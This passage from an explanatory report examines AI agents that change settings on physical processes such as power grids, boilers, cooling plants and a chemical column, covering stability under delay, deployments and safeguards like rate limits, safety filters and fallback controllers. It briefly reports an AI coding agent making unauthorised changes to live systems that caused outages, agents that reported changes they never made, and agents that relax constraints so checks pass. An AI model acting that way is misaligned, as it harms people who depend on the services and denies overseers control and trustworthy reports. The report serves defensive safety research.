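| 118 substations, with random outages | DQN | 7% | 19% |
| 118 substations, with random outages | PPO | 4% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with random outages | SAC | 1% | 15% |

Every controller did better when it could act less often. Part of the gain may have come from easier training, because a controller that acts only when the grid is under strain has fewer situations to learn. On the larger grid, restricting when controllers acted was far from enough.

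Training a controller to respect limits worked less well than imposing a rule from outside. Marchesini and colleagues trained a controller with a version of PPO that penalized overloads and other violations. Even on the small grid, it controlled the system poorly and often exceeded the limits, and its overloads were more severe than those of the controllers without penalties.

A power grid can also fail when its controller does nothing. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), a controller that never acted kept a 14-substation grid running for only 10.5% of the 8,064 steps. The best controller, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, lasted for 98.4%, compared with 91.8% for the best version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The AlphaZero-style controller searches through possible sequences of actions before choosing one, and it intervenes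 only when the load on a line crosses a threshold.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that is a useful comparison because its decision rule is not learned. The entry generates possible actions with conventional optimisation, simulates most of them ten minutes ahead and chooses the best. On a grid with 118 substations, it completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. The researchers tried adding learned components in three places and found no detectable benefit, but they caution that this applies only to the models they tested.

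Their other tests come closest to comparing guarded and unguarded control. One component of the full controller, an existing optimisation program called OptimCVXPY, calculates changes to generation and storage. Running alone, it completed only 70 of 764 scenarios, while a controller that did nothing completed 152. It failed mostly because it called for changes that generators could not deliver. The full controller, which carried out OptimCVXPY's proposals only after checking them in simulation, completed 706 scenarios with the program and 631 without it. The check does not explain the whole difference between 70 and 706, because the full controller had many other parts.

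Krame Kadurha and colleagues also found that generators had less room left to reduce their output in runs that ended because the generators could not deliver a change. The median was 79 MW in those runs and 151 MW in completed runs. The highest line loads did not differ in the same way, so monitoring them would have missed this warning sign. A series of permitted changes can therefore use up a plant's room to respond while the most obvious measurement remains normal.

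These simulations are less informative about speed. They calculate a new steady state for the grid at each step, so an action takes full effect by the next step and there is no dead time. The final collapse of the Iberian grid would fit within a single step. The comparisons also kept the waiting time fixed, so they do not show how the controllers would have behaved without a waiting time.

### The missing experiment

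None of these experiments both varied how often an agent could act on a process with dead time and measured when the process reached its protective limits. Joo and Kim's agents controlled a slow plant but received a prompt only every ten minutes. The agents that recovered from simulated faults usually made few corrections, and the grid experiments had no dead time.

A small water loop or a pair of laboratory heaters would be enough for such a test. Researchers could give the same agent the same goal and change only the minimum interval between its commands, from a few seconds to several times the process's dead time. For each interval, they would record the largest swing, the time until an alarm and the time until an automatic trip. The process would have to keep running while the model decided. Because a language model's answers vary, each interval would need many runs.

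The delay equation predicts that, with a dead time of 60 seconds, a simple controller that corrects half of the error each time will settle if it acts every 30 seconds and swing ever wider if it acts every 20. A language model might remain stable at shorter intervals if it allowed for its earlier commands. Repeating the test with and without a record of past commands in the prompt would show how much that record helps.

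Experimenters would also need to run the agent both with and without a checking program. The runs without one are the only direct way to find out how much of the good behaviour in existing experiments comes from the agent and how much from the checking program. Those runs should be done in a simulator or on equipment too small to do harm.

Theory cannot yet replace this test because there are no formal stability proofs for language models in control loops, which Du and Chan call the field's central open problem. Researchers could also use the same equipment to test Eslami and Yu's switching condition by adding artificial delays to the agent's decisions.

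## What AI systems in service, incident records and forecasts show

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but a few sites have let AI change their settings for months or years. Most public information about these sites comes from the companies that built or bought the systems.

### Cooling systems

In 2016, Google gave its data centre operators an AI system that recommended cooling settings, but the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a later version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the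 choice against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could take over at any time.

Google reported that energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months. It had limited the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Other operators will also be tempted to loosen limits that cost them money, especially after a long period without trouble.

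In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar design at a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their agent also acted every five minutes. It considered about 100,000 combinations of settings, predicted the energy use and most extreme readings for each over a coming period, and rejected any that seemed likely to break one of 24 limits. The building's management system could still alter a command before it reached the equipment. The agent and the conventional controller ran on alternate days, and the agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept to the limits about as often as the conventional controller.

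Looking ahead helps prevent the hospital agent's mistake, because the agent judges a setting by its effect over time, not just by the next reading. This works only if the predictions are good. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often did not depend on the agent's actions at all. The conventional controller had seldom varied its settings, so the historical data contained little evidence of what a change would do, and a model could fit the data well without learning the effects of changes. Even years of data from a steadily run plant may therefore be poor training data for an agent. The researchers detected the fault by calculating the model's response to small changes, such as moving a chiller's setpoint by 0.5 °F, and comparing it with what engineers expected.

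The agent's possible actions also had different timescales. A new water flow setting took effect within about five minutes, but the chillers' starting order could change only every few weeks. The researchers did not let the agent control the starting order, and they used a separate higher-level policy for other slow decisions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not include Google's data centres among its confirmed cases of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there.

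### A distillation column and a gas plant

Since 2022, a learned controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa has directly operated two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The controller must keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

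Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then acted by itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the following year that ENEOS had formally adopted it. The two companies report that it uses 40% less steam than manual control did. An ENEOS manager said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

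Two Yokogawa accounts of the project leave some doubt about how robust the original model was. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's case study of the project, describes a new and more stable version that went into use after the shutdown. The accounts could both be true if the engineers replaced a model that still worked, but most of the years of good results would then have come from later versions.

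During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller was apparently doing nothing wrong, but an operator who sees an unfamiliar, permitted action must decide whether it is a mistake or a better method. In a faster process, a phone call could take up all the time available to respond. Staff now trust the controller, and one put its reliability at "100%". That trust could make them slower to step in if it ever went wrong.

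Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several agents using the same algorithm control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a liquid called an amine to remove gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, then cleans the amine with steam for reuse. The company trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. It reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5% and operators intervened manually far less often, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa calls the agents coordinated but does not explain what prevents them from interfering with each other.

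None of these accounts gives the time between the AI's actions. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller as running on a separate computer, at about the supervisory level, that communicates with the plant's ordinary control system. But Yokogawa (2023) also sells the algorithm for small industrial computers close to the equipment, with control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. Customers who are not AI experts can build a model and install it themselves.

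A cycle of one reading every 10 milliseconds suits fast equipment. In a process with a dead time of 60 seconds, the controller would take 6,000 readings before the effect of a correction showed. According to the delay equation, a simple controller would become unstable if it corrected more than about 0.026% of the error at each reading. A learned controller may behave differently, but a customer who tested it only on a simulator without the right delay might not discover any instability until the controller was running the plant.

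### A language-model agent at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to dozens of experiments at once. Losing the beam stops them all for at least 30 minutes and possibly several hours. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that can change the machine's settings.

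In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to move a set of adjustable magnets through 30 positions and back while measuring the size of the beam. The agent found the right signals among more than 230,000 in the control system, made a plan, wrote a program and ran it. Preparing the experiment took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the measurements took about an hour.

The accelerator's operators must approve all write access. The agent writes a program and then runs it, so one approval may cover dozens of setpoint changes for each magnet, and the operator has to find any mistake before the program starts. The program waited five seconds after each change because the user had asked for that, and Hellert and colleagues did not test whether the agent would have chosen a suitable wait by itself. The program followed a fixed sequence rather than correcting towards a target, so it could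 not overcorrect as the hospital agent did.

Osprey, the software behind the agent, can also restrict which settings an agent may change and by how much. Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* reports that other accelerators, fusion facilities and observatories are adopting Osprey. Each facility decides which steps need approval, so some may let agents do more without approval than the Advanced Light Source does.

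### Grid control rooms in 2026

AI agents are also used in grid control rooms, but mainly as advisers. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 panel about AI already in use. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells such software and organised the panel.

The most developed example came from California's grid operator, CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 700 new requests to take generators or transmission lines out of service, usually for work on them. Each night, OATI's agents check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, and staff review the results and make the decisions. Another agent monitors critical outages continuously and warns of new problems. Wrong advice could lead someone to approve an unsafe outage, but reviewers have far more time to catch the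 mistake than an operator has during a growing swing.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a design in which agents would go further, checking the grid for overloads and testing a recommended action in conventional power-flow software. It warned that out-of-date data could lead to wrong answers and possibly cascading failures. Only four organisations spoke on the panel, so control rooms elsewhere may already give AI more authority.

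| System | Time between actions | What the AI can change | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres, 2018 | 5 minutes | Cooling settings | Operators can take over at any time |
| Campus and mixed-use building | 5 minutes | 12 cooling settings and switches | Managers help to set the limits |
| ENEOS distillation column | Not given | Two valves | Operators can stop the AI |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not given | Acid gas removal | Operators intervene less often than before |
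| Advanced Light Source | At least 5 seconds in the demonstration | Settings that an operator has approved | Operators approve all write access |
| CAISO | Nightly reports, continuous monitoring | Nothing on the grid itself | Staff make every decision |

None of these systems is known to let a language model act on a slow process every few seconds. Their good results are evidence that AI can run a plant safely under tight restrictions, but they are little guide to what would happen without those restrictions.

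### Dutch batteries and a shared signal

The Netherlands has had a problem close to the one that control theory predicts when several agents read one sensor. An electricity grid must keep generation and demand equal at every moment. TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, buys reserve power to correct any difference and publishes the size of the correction so that others can help. The figures on its *balance delta* page are updated once a minute, with an unavoidable delay of a few minutes. Companies earn money when their batteries or generators help correct the imbalance, and pay when they make it worse. TenneT calls this passive balancing on its *balancing markets* page.

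As more fast equipment joined in, the combined response began to overcorrect imbalances on the grid. In March 2025 the country's grid operators proposed a rule change to the energy regulator in Netbeheer Nederland's *codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*. TenneT had found that units reacting very quickly to the published figures were turning surpluses into shortages and back again. On one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00 while four large grid users switched rapidly on and off. The weather was an unlikely cause because all four switched at the same time. The average size of the fluctuations within each quarter of an hour rose from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024.

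The swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid. The grid operators warned that in extreme cases the swings could cause an emergency with far-reaching consequences, though the proposal does not describe anyone losing power.

TenneT's first response, in December 2024, was to increase the delay on the figures to five minutes, which it intended as a temporary measure. A longer delay makes a feedback loop less stable if everyone reacts as strongly as before, but TenneT expected companies to react less to older information. The measure helps only if their reactions weaken enough to make up for the added delay.

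The proposed rule would instead limit how fast a unit may change its output when it responds to the figures. Units of up to 500 MW could change by at most 20% of their capacity per minute, and larger ones by at most 100 MW per minute. Units that could not limit their rate of change would have to stop responding to the figures. The rule would not apply when the grid operator has asked for a fast response.

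Under this rule, a battery could still go from idle to full power within five minutes, the length of the temporary delay, so it could deliver its whole response before the published figures reflected any of it. The limit would work better with the shorter delay that TenneT wanted to restore. The limit also applies to each unit separately, so 5 GW of batteries following the signal could together change their power by 1 GW in a minute without breaking the rule. The grid operators acknowledged that the rule would not be enough by itself and were also considering stopping publication of the figures during oscillations.

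They decided against ending publication altogether, because TenneT would then have to buy more reserve power. In their comments on the proposal, two trade associations, Energy Storage NL and Energie Nederland, accepted that fast equipment had caused oscillations but argued that passive balancing had helped the grid for years. They objected to slower responses and older data. Hiding the figures might not stop companies from reacting to imbalance prices. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information close to real time* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) found that companies respond to these prices even where the rules forbid it, because the prices reward them for doing so.

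The grid operators said the proposed limit for batteries and flexible demand would apply to units of 1 MW or more, which leaves out household equipment. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) examines the related risk that short-term market prices could lead household equipment to overload local grids.

The proposal does not mention AI, and simple trading software could produce the same behaviour. Still, this is the best documented case here of equipment in ordinary service overcorrecting because its information was late, which could happen without any battery being faulty. AI agents trading on the same figures would face the same delay, and if many used the same model, they might react even more alike than today's software does.

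### The Kiro outages

The nearest known case of an AI agent interrupting a service was in cloud computing. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news coverage. According to its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, Amazon's cloud business had at least two outages after Kiro, its AI coding agent, made unauthorised changes to live systems. One lasted 13 hours, and customers had trouble with a service for managing their cloud costs. An AI model wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD notes that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

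Amazon attributed the outages to user error, but the agent could also have been the direct cause. Both would be true if an employee gave an agent more access than its task required and the agent then made a change that caused an outage. A company that blames the user may improve its training and permissions, while one that blames the agent may also restrict the commands themselves.

The outages resemble the hospital accident in that an agent with write access changed a working system and people then lost a service. But no physical process was involved, and the OECD's summary does not suggest that Kiro repeated a correction because it could not yet see the effect. The summary also gives no timing, so it is unclear whether a person could have stopped the change. The outages therefore support limiting what agents may change more than they support any conclusion about how fast agents should act.

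The OECD's monitor classifies the outages as harm to critical infrastructure because many businesses depend on cloud services. A count of AI incidents in that category would include a faulty cost-management tool but could miss the Dutch power swings, because no public document attributes them to AI.

### Why so few reports exist

So far, few AI systems can write settings in essential services, and the known ones have run for a short time. Statisticians often use a simple rule for such records. If a system has run for N years without a failure, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as:

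3 ÷ N failures per year

For the four years at ENEOS, that upper limit is 0.75 failures a year, or one every 16 months. The real rate is probably far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that. To support even the rate that HSE accepts for an ordinary control system, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a single AI controller would have to run for about 34 years without one. A hundred similar controllers could accumulate the same operating time in about four months, if their operators reported every failure and the plants were alike enough to compare.

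Operators have little reason to publish those failures. Plant data can reveal production methods and security weaknesses, and a vendor is more likely to announce a saving than a shutdown. In their accounts of the ENEOS column, the companies reported the steam savings but not how often the fixed limits blocked the AI. That frequency would be more useful for judging the risk.

Staff may also attribute an accident to something other than the agent that caused it. If the hospital's boiler shut down, a technician might log only that the high-limit control had tripped, replace a sensor and restart the boiler without checking the agent's commands. The agent might give a false account if asked, as in Joo and Kim's experiment, so investigators would need a separate command log, kept long enough to compare with the plant's readings.

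These reasons apply less to large accidents. A national blackout would lead to a public investigation, as the Iberian one did, and investigators would probably examine any AI that had been changing settings. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that AI agents haven't caused disasters than that they haven't caused brief shutdowns, worn valves or swings that an operator stopped in time.

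### Gartner's forecast

The research company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" by 2028. The prediction concerns AI in cyber-physical systems, which include industrial control systems, robots and drones. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggested the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point.

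The announcement gives no probability. It also gives no method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prediction comes from incident data, interviews or the analysts' judgement. It refers clients to a longer Gartner report on emerging risks.

It would also be hard to tell whether Gartner's forecast had come true. Gartner does not define how much of a service must stop, or for how long. "By 2028" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. If AI caused a blackout like the Iberian one, it is unclear whether it would count, because Spain is only a permanent guest of the G20, and the European Union, which is a member, is not a country.

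The prediction can still be turned into a rough rate. If such shutdowns happen at random with an average of r per year, the chance of at least one within t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

The period from the announcement to the end of 2028 is almost three years. There would be an even chance of a shutdown in that time if the G20 countries together averaged about one every four years. A 90% chance, which is closer to what "will" suggests, would require an average of about one every 15 months. No known shutdown of this kind has happened yet, so the higher rate would require a rapid increase in the number of AI systems with authority over essential services, or a large increase in how often they fail.

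Gartner's example is a power grid whose AI mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. Gartner describes modern grids as relying on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time. The control-room agents on OATI's panel had no such authority, and underfrequency relays respond to the measured frequency, whatever an AI model predicts. The example could happen only if someone connected a prediction to the switches, or if operators followed bad advice quickly and on a large scale. Either is possible by 2028, particularly if grid operators give their advisory systems more authority, as Google did with its cooling system two years after introducing it.

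Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, testing on a digital twin, and monitoring that can reverse changes to the AI. Its prediction covers a different set of accidents from the hospital example. A single wrong command caused by a misplaced decimal would fulfil the prediction, even though it involves no repeated corrections. If an agent configured as its owners intended overcorrected until a plant shut down, Gartner might not count that as misconfiguration.

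## Safeguards between the agent and the equipment

An agent can overcorrect even when it is configured as its owners intended, so a plant needs safeguards beyond correct configuration. Most of them belong in a separate program that receives the agent's commands and controls what reaches the equipment. Written instructions to the agent are a weaker safeguard, because a language model may not follow them. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the agent has no safety logic of its own, and the coating machine's control software limits it "by construction rather than by instruction".

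### Limits on change

The simplest safeguards restrict how a setting may change, whatever the agent's reasons. An absolute range fixes the highest and lowest values, which catches a misplaced decimal point. A step limit caps the size of one change, which catches a single extreme command. A waiting time sets the minimum interval between changes. A cumulative change limit, which MCAS lacked, caps how far the setting may move in total and so stops a long run of changes in one direction.

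Only the waiting time removes the cause of overcorrection. The table shows the effect of adding one limit at a time to the ten-second agent from the control-theory example. The agent corrects half of the error each time (K = 0.5). The process has 60 seconds of dead time, and the temperature again starts 4 degrees too high.

| Limit | What the temperature does |
|---|---|
| None | Swings ever wider: 11 degrees too low, 27 too high, 66 too low |
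| Step limit of 0.5 degrees | Keeps swinging 2.75 degrees either way, every 260 seconds |
| Cumulative limit: at most 6 degrees from the starting setting | Keeps swinging between 2 degrees too low and 5.5 too high, every 200 seconds |
| Cumulative limit: at most 6 degrees of movement, counting both directions | Stops 2 degrees too low and stays there |
| Waiting time of 60 seconds | Overshoots by 1 degree, then settles |
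| Waiting time of 70 seconds | Settles without overshooting |

The step limit has no effect on errors below 1 degree, so near the target the agent still corrects half of the error every ten seconds and the process can't settle. A cap on the distance from the starting setting, like an absolute range, limits the size of the swing but doesn't stop it. A cap on total movement in both directions stops the swing, but only because the agent uses up its allowance in three commands. If the allowance renews every hour, the agent can start the swing again an hour later.

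A waiting time has to suit the longest dead time the process can have. If the pump slowed and the dead time doubled to 120 seconds, a 60-second wait would still keep this loop stable, because the limit on K would be 0.62. With a dead time of 180 seconds, the limit falls to 0.45 and the swing returns. Waiting also slows the response to real disturbances. If the temperature jumps just after a command, about two minutes pass before any correction shows.

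The evidence for waiting times is mostly mathematical, because Joo and Kim's live runs never tested theirs. Their cumulative limit was slightly too tight to allow the full temperature rise the task required.

### How a rate limit can cause oscillation

A step limit and a waiting time together make a rate limit, such as 1 degree a minute. Aircraft designers have long known that a rate limit inside a feedback loop can cause problems. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, describe software limiters that keep the flight computer's commands within the speed the Gripen fighter's hydraulics can achieve. While a limiter slows a command, the control surface lags behind the pilot's input. An unstable aircraft of this type can typically tolerate an extra lag of only an eighth of a cycle, and the limiter can add much of that. The pilot's corrections may then take effect late enough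 to enlarge the aircraft's swings.

An AI agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the once-a-minute agent keeps a running total of what the setting should be, and a limiter moves the real setting towards that total by at most 1 degree a minute. Starting from an error of 4 degrees, the temperature overshoots by 2.5 degrees, compared with 1 degree without the limiter. Starting from 8 degrees, it overshoots by 6.5 degrees instead of 2. By the eighth minute, the agent is asking for a cut of 22 degrees when 8 would be enough, and it needs many more minutes to remove the excess.

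Starting each correction from the actual setting reduces the overshoot to half a degree, with the same limiter and an initial error of 4 degrees. The checking program should put the actual setting into every prompt automatically, because Joo and Kim's agents sometimes reported read-back values for changes they had never made.

Engineers can also modify the limiter. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that a compensated design recovers much of the lost timing. But *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) notes that adding a filter to enforce a rate limit introduces further lag.

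Rate limits may cause less of the oscillation than people attribute to them. *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* (Mitchell, Kish and Seo) reports that many of the aircraft involved seemed prone to oscillation before any limiting began. Plants should still test their limits with large disturbances as well as small ones. *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues, 2017) describes oscillations that a simulation starting close to normal operation can miss, because the system settles after a small disturbance but keeps oscillating after a large one.

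### Slow supervision

Another approach is to let the agent adjust targets while a proven fast controller holds the process to them. If the agent responds late or not at all, the controller keeps the process at its old target. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) applies this to radio transmission. A language model turns an operator's written policy into priorities for several channels, and a fast controller divides the transmitter's power among them. The controller keeps to the power limit whatever the model produces. If a call to the model fails, the system keeps running on the last valid priorities. The software also averages new priorities with old ones, which reduces the effect of a single bad output but adds some lag.

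*Thinking fast and slow* (Mathur, 2026) proposes a similar division for electricity grids. Simple logic in each solar inverter would react immediately to local voltage, while a slower central agent would set tap changers, voltage regulators and capacitor banks for the whole grid. Mathur has not yet built a demonstration.

Slow supervision does not by itself prevent the hospital accident. The agent there was already a supervisor, since it changed only the boiler's setpoint and left the PLC to control the burner. The arrangement works only if the supervisor acts slowly compared with the process.

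In *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems published in August, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) base the agent's pace on the people around it. They ask where the agent's decisions take effect without a person in between, and how much time people have to react there.

| Role | Example | Time scale | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Monitoring | Any | Use the information |
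| Advice | Day-ahead plans, outage schedules | Hours to days | Approve every decision |
| Approval | Rescheduling generation during the day | Minutes to hours | Check the work at set stages |
| Envelope | Voltage control, battery scheduling | Seconds to minutes | Set the bounds and step in if the agent leaves them |
| Negotiation | Commitments by groups of small generators | The market's settlement cycle | Audit afterwards |

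Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of the protection and frequency-control loops that act within milliseconds to seconds. For rescheduling during the day, which runs on a 15-minute cycle, they reject an advisory role for agents because staff would have to understand and act on a complete plan every cycle, which takes more time than checking the agents' work at set stages.

The envelope role, in which people step in only after the agent has left its bounds, carries the most risk of this kind of accident. An operator may need five or ten minutes to respond to a process that changes within one minute. The bounds therefore need to limit how fast the agent can change a setting, as well as the range of values it can choose.

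Zhang and colleagues also describe a failure that a check on individual commands would miss. When a scheduling problem has no solution, an agent may relax a constraint to get one. Every later check then passes because it uses the relaxed problem. Their remedy is an outside program that checks the agent's statement of the problem instead of its actions, and can veto it.

The framework has not been tested experimentally. A safe pace also depends on the process's delay, not only on human reaction time, so changes need a second minimum interval based on that delay. An operator could comfortably approve a change to Joo and Kim's chamber every ten minutes, but eighteen changes would then go through before the chamber had completed two thirds of its response to the first.

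### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command against a model of the process and alters those that would take it out of a safe region. The usual method relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the filter requires that:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the process may approach the edge of the safe region. The permitted speed falls as the process nears the edge and reaches zero there. The filter intervenes only when the agent's command breaks this condition, substituting the nearest command that satisfies it, so the agent can act freely well inside the safe region.

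For a boiler with a maximum of 90 °C, h could be 90 minus the water temperature. If α is 0.1 per minute, the filter lets the water warm by up to 1.5 °C a minute at 75 °C, up to 0.5 °C a minute at 85 °C, and not at all at 90 °C. With a correct model and fresh readings, the water never goes above 90 °C, even if the agent always requests full heat.

Errors in the model or the sensor shift that limit. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the water can reach 93 °C. If the model leaves out a source of heat that adds 0.5 °C a minute, the water can approach 95 °C. Old readings can also let the water get too hot. If the water starts at 75 °C and the filter uses temperatures that are ten minutes old, like those at the far end of the hospital's pipes, it allows a rise of 1.5 °C a minute for the first ten minutes, which takes the water to 90 °C. The permitted rate then falls to zero over the next ten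 minutes, and the water reaches 97.5 °C.

Surveys attach similar conditions to these filters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists assumptions about the measured state, the model, its uncertainty and whether any safe command exists. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites evidence that barrier filters can work inside a language model's planning loop without stopping it from finishing its task, provided the model of the process is accurate enough. *Physical AI* (2026) describes another type, the predictive filter, which accepts a command only if it would leave a safe way back. Predictive filters suit slow processes better because they can predict beyond the dead time, but they depend even more on the model.

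Many plants have no such model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes building the filter from logs instead. Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts that describe the situation, and the method uses past runs to estimate how likely each action is to lead to irreversible harm. It then caps that risk for any agent that uses the filter. The researchers built one filter from a scripted agent's logs and tested it with that agent and three language models. Logs from a steadily run plant may again be too uniform to build such a filter.

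### Fallback controllers

A filter corrects individual commands, while a fallback controller takes over the whole job. The best-known arrangement, called Simplex, has an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple one that engineers have, and a program that switches between them. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule from a barrier function. The program hands control to the fallback if:

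predicted h after the next step − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also hands over if the process comes too close to the edge of the region in which that error bound holds. To return control to the AI, the program requires a margin:

h ≥ m × length of one step × |dh/dt|

Here m is a number of steps greater than one. The margin discourages the rapid switching that can destabilise a process.

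The barrier must leave enough margin for the fallback to act. Suppose hot metal in the boiler warms the water by another 3 °C after the burner stops. If the water must not exceed 90 °C, h should be 87 minus the water temperature. At 82 °C, a command expected to warm the water by 3 °C in the next minute, give or take 1 °C, leaves h at 1 or more, so the program allows it. At 84 °C, the same command could take h to −1, so the fallback takes over. If m is 5 and the water then cools by 1 °C a minute, the agent gets control back at 82 °C.

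Damare and colleagues tested the design on a detailed simulation of a small grid, where a neural network controlled the voltage of a solar plant in steps of 3.2 milliseconds. To check that the rule did not switch too early, they first used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The program switched to the fallback about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed its limit. The trained network then ran 100 times on each of three versions of the grid without triggering a switch, and it steadied the voltage about 30% sooner than the fallback.

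The researchers also searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's inputs that would mislead it. They found between five and eight such cases for each version of the grid. The network broke the voltage limit in all of them when it ran alone and in none when the fallback was available.

The test conditions were favourable, because the mathematical model behind the rule matched the simulated grid's voltage to within about 0.2% and the researchers left systems with noisy or otherwise uncertain behaviour to future work. A margin of three steps is enough only when the fallback's commands take effect almost at once. In a process with 60 seconds of dead time, the program would have to predict more than a minute ahead, and its predictions would be less accurate.

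Simplex also doesn't keep the process steady, only within its limit. In the boiler example, an agent that kept demanding heat could drive the water to 84 °C, where Simplex would take control, then start again when it got control back at 82 °C. Nothing would overheat, but the burner would keep switching on and off. A plant could prevent this by locking the agent out after a few handovers.

### Trying a command in simulation first

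A plant with a good simulator can test each proposed change in simulation before allowing it on the equipment. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, applied this method to machines that pass a thin film over a series of rollers. A language model proposed new controller settings. The software accepted them only if the simulated machine stayed within its motor limits, performed better than before, and still behaved acceptably when the simulator's parameters varied.

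The researchers deliberately gave the simulator wrong values, some off by as much as half, and used a second simulation in place of the real machine. The first controller's average tension error was 0.38 newtons in the faulty simulator but 2.36 on the stand-in machine. Two rounds of approved changes reduced that to 1.04, better than a conventional controller's 1.62. The loop recovered from the poor model only by running a poorly tuned controller on the stand-in machine and using the results to improve it. In a chemical reactor, that first run might cause an accident. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

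A simulation catches overcorrection only if it includes earlier changes that have not yet taken effect. In the example of the ten-second agent, if each test starts from the current temperature alone, every cut of 2 degrees appears to reduce the error from 4 degrees to 2, and the software approves all seven. If the test includes pending changes, the first two cuts bring the predicted error to zero and the third fails the test.

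The test should also cover the whole path to the new state. Zhang and colleagues warn that a sequence of switching operations can break a limit along the way and still end within all of them. They also count it as a failure if the agent can choose its own simulator, since it could pick one too crude to reveal the problem.

According to Du and Chan, systems that send rejected plans back to a language model often run out of time before getting a valid one, so the fallback controller has to be ready to take over.

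### Counting reversals

A detector could recognise a swing by counting how often the agent reverses direction, without any model of the process. An agent that cuts a setting, raises it and cuts it again within a few minutes is probably reacting to the delayed effects of its own changes. The threshold should allow at least one reversal, because one of Joo and Kim's agents raised the humidity setpoint and then sensibly lowered it halfway.

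The detector's response matters more than its threshold. The ten-second agent first reverses direction at 90 seconds and again at 200. If the detector froze the setting at the second reversal, the temperature would climb to 27 degrees above the target and stay there. Freezing at the first reversal would leave it 11 degrees too low. The agent reverses as the temperature passes the target, when the excess correction yet to take effect is largest, so freezing holds the setting at the extreme of its swing.

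The detector should instead restore the last setting at which the process was steady, or start the fallback controller. The pending changes would still take effect, and the temperature would still reach 27 degrees before its error returned to the original 4 degrees. A cumulative limit would reduce that peak. No known experiment has tested a reversal detector on an AI agent, although one could easily be added to the heater or water-loop test proposed earlier.

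### Approval and emergency override

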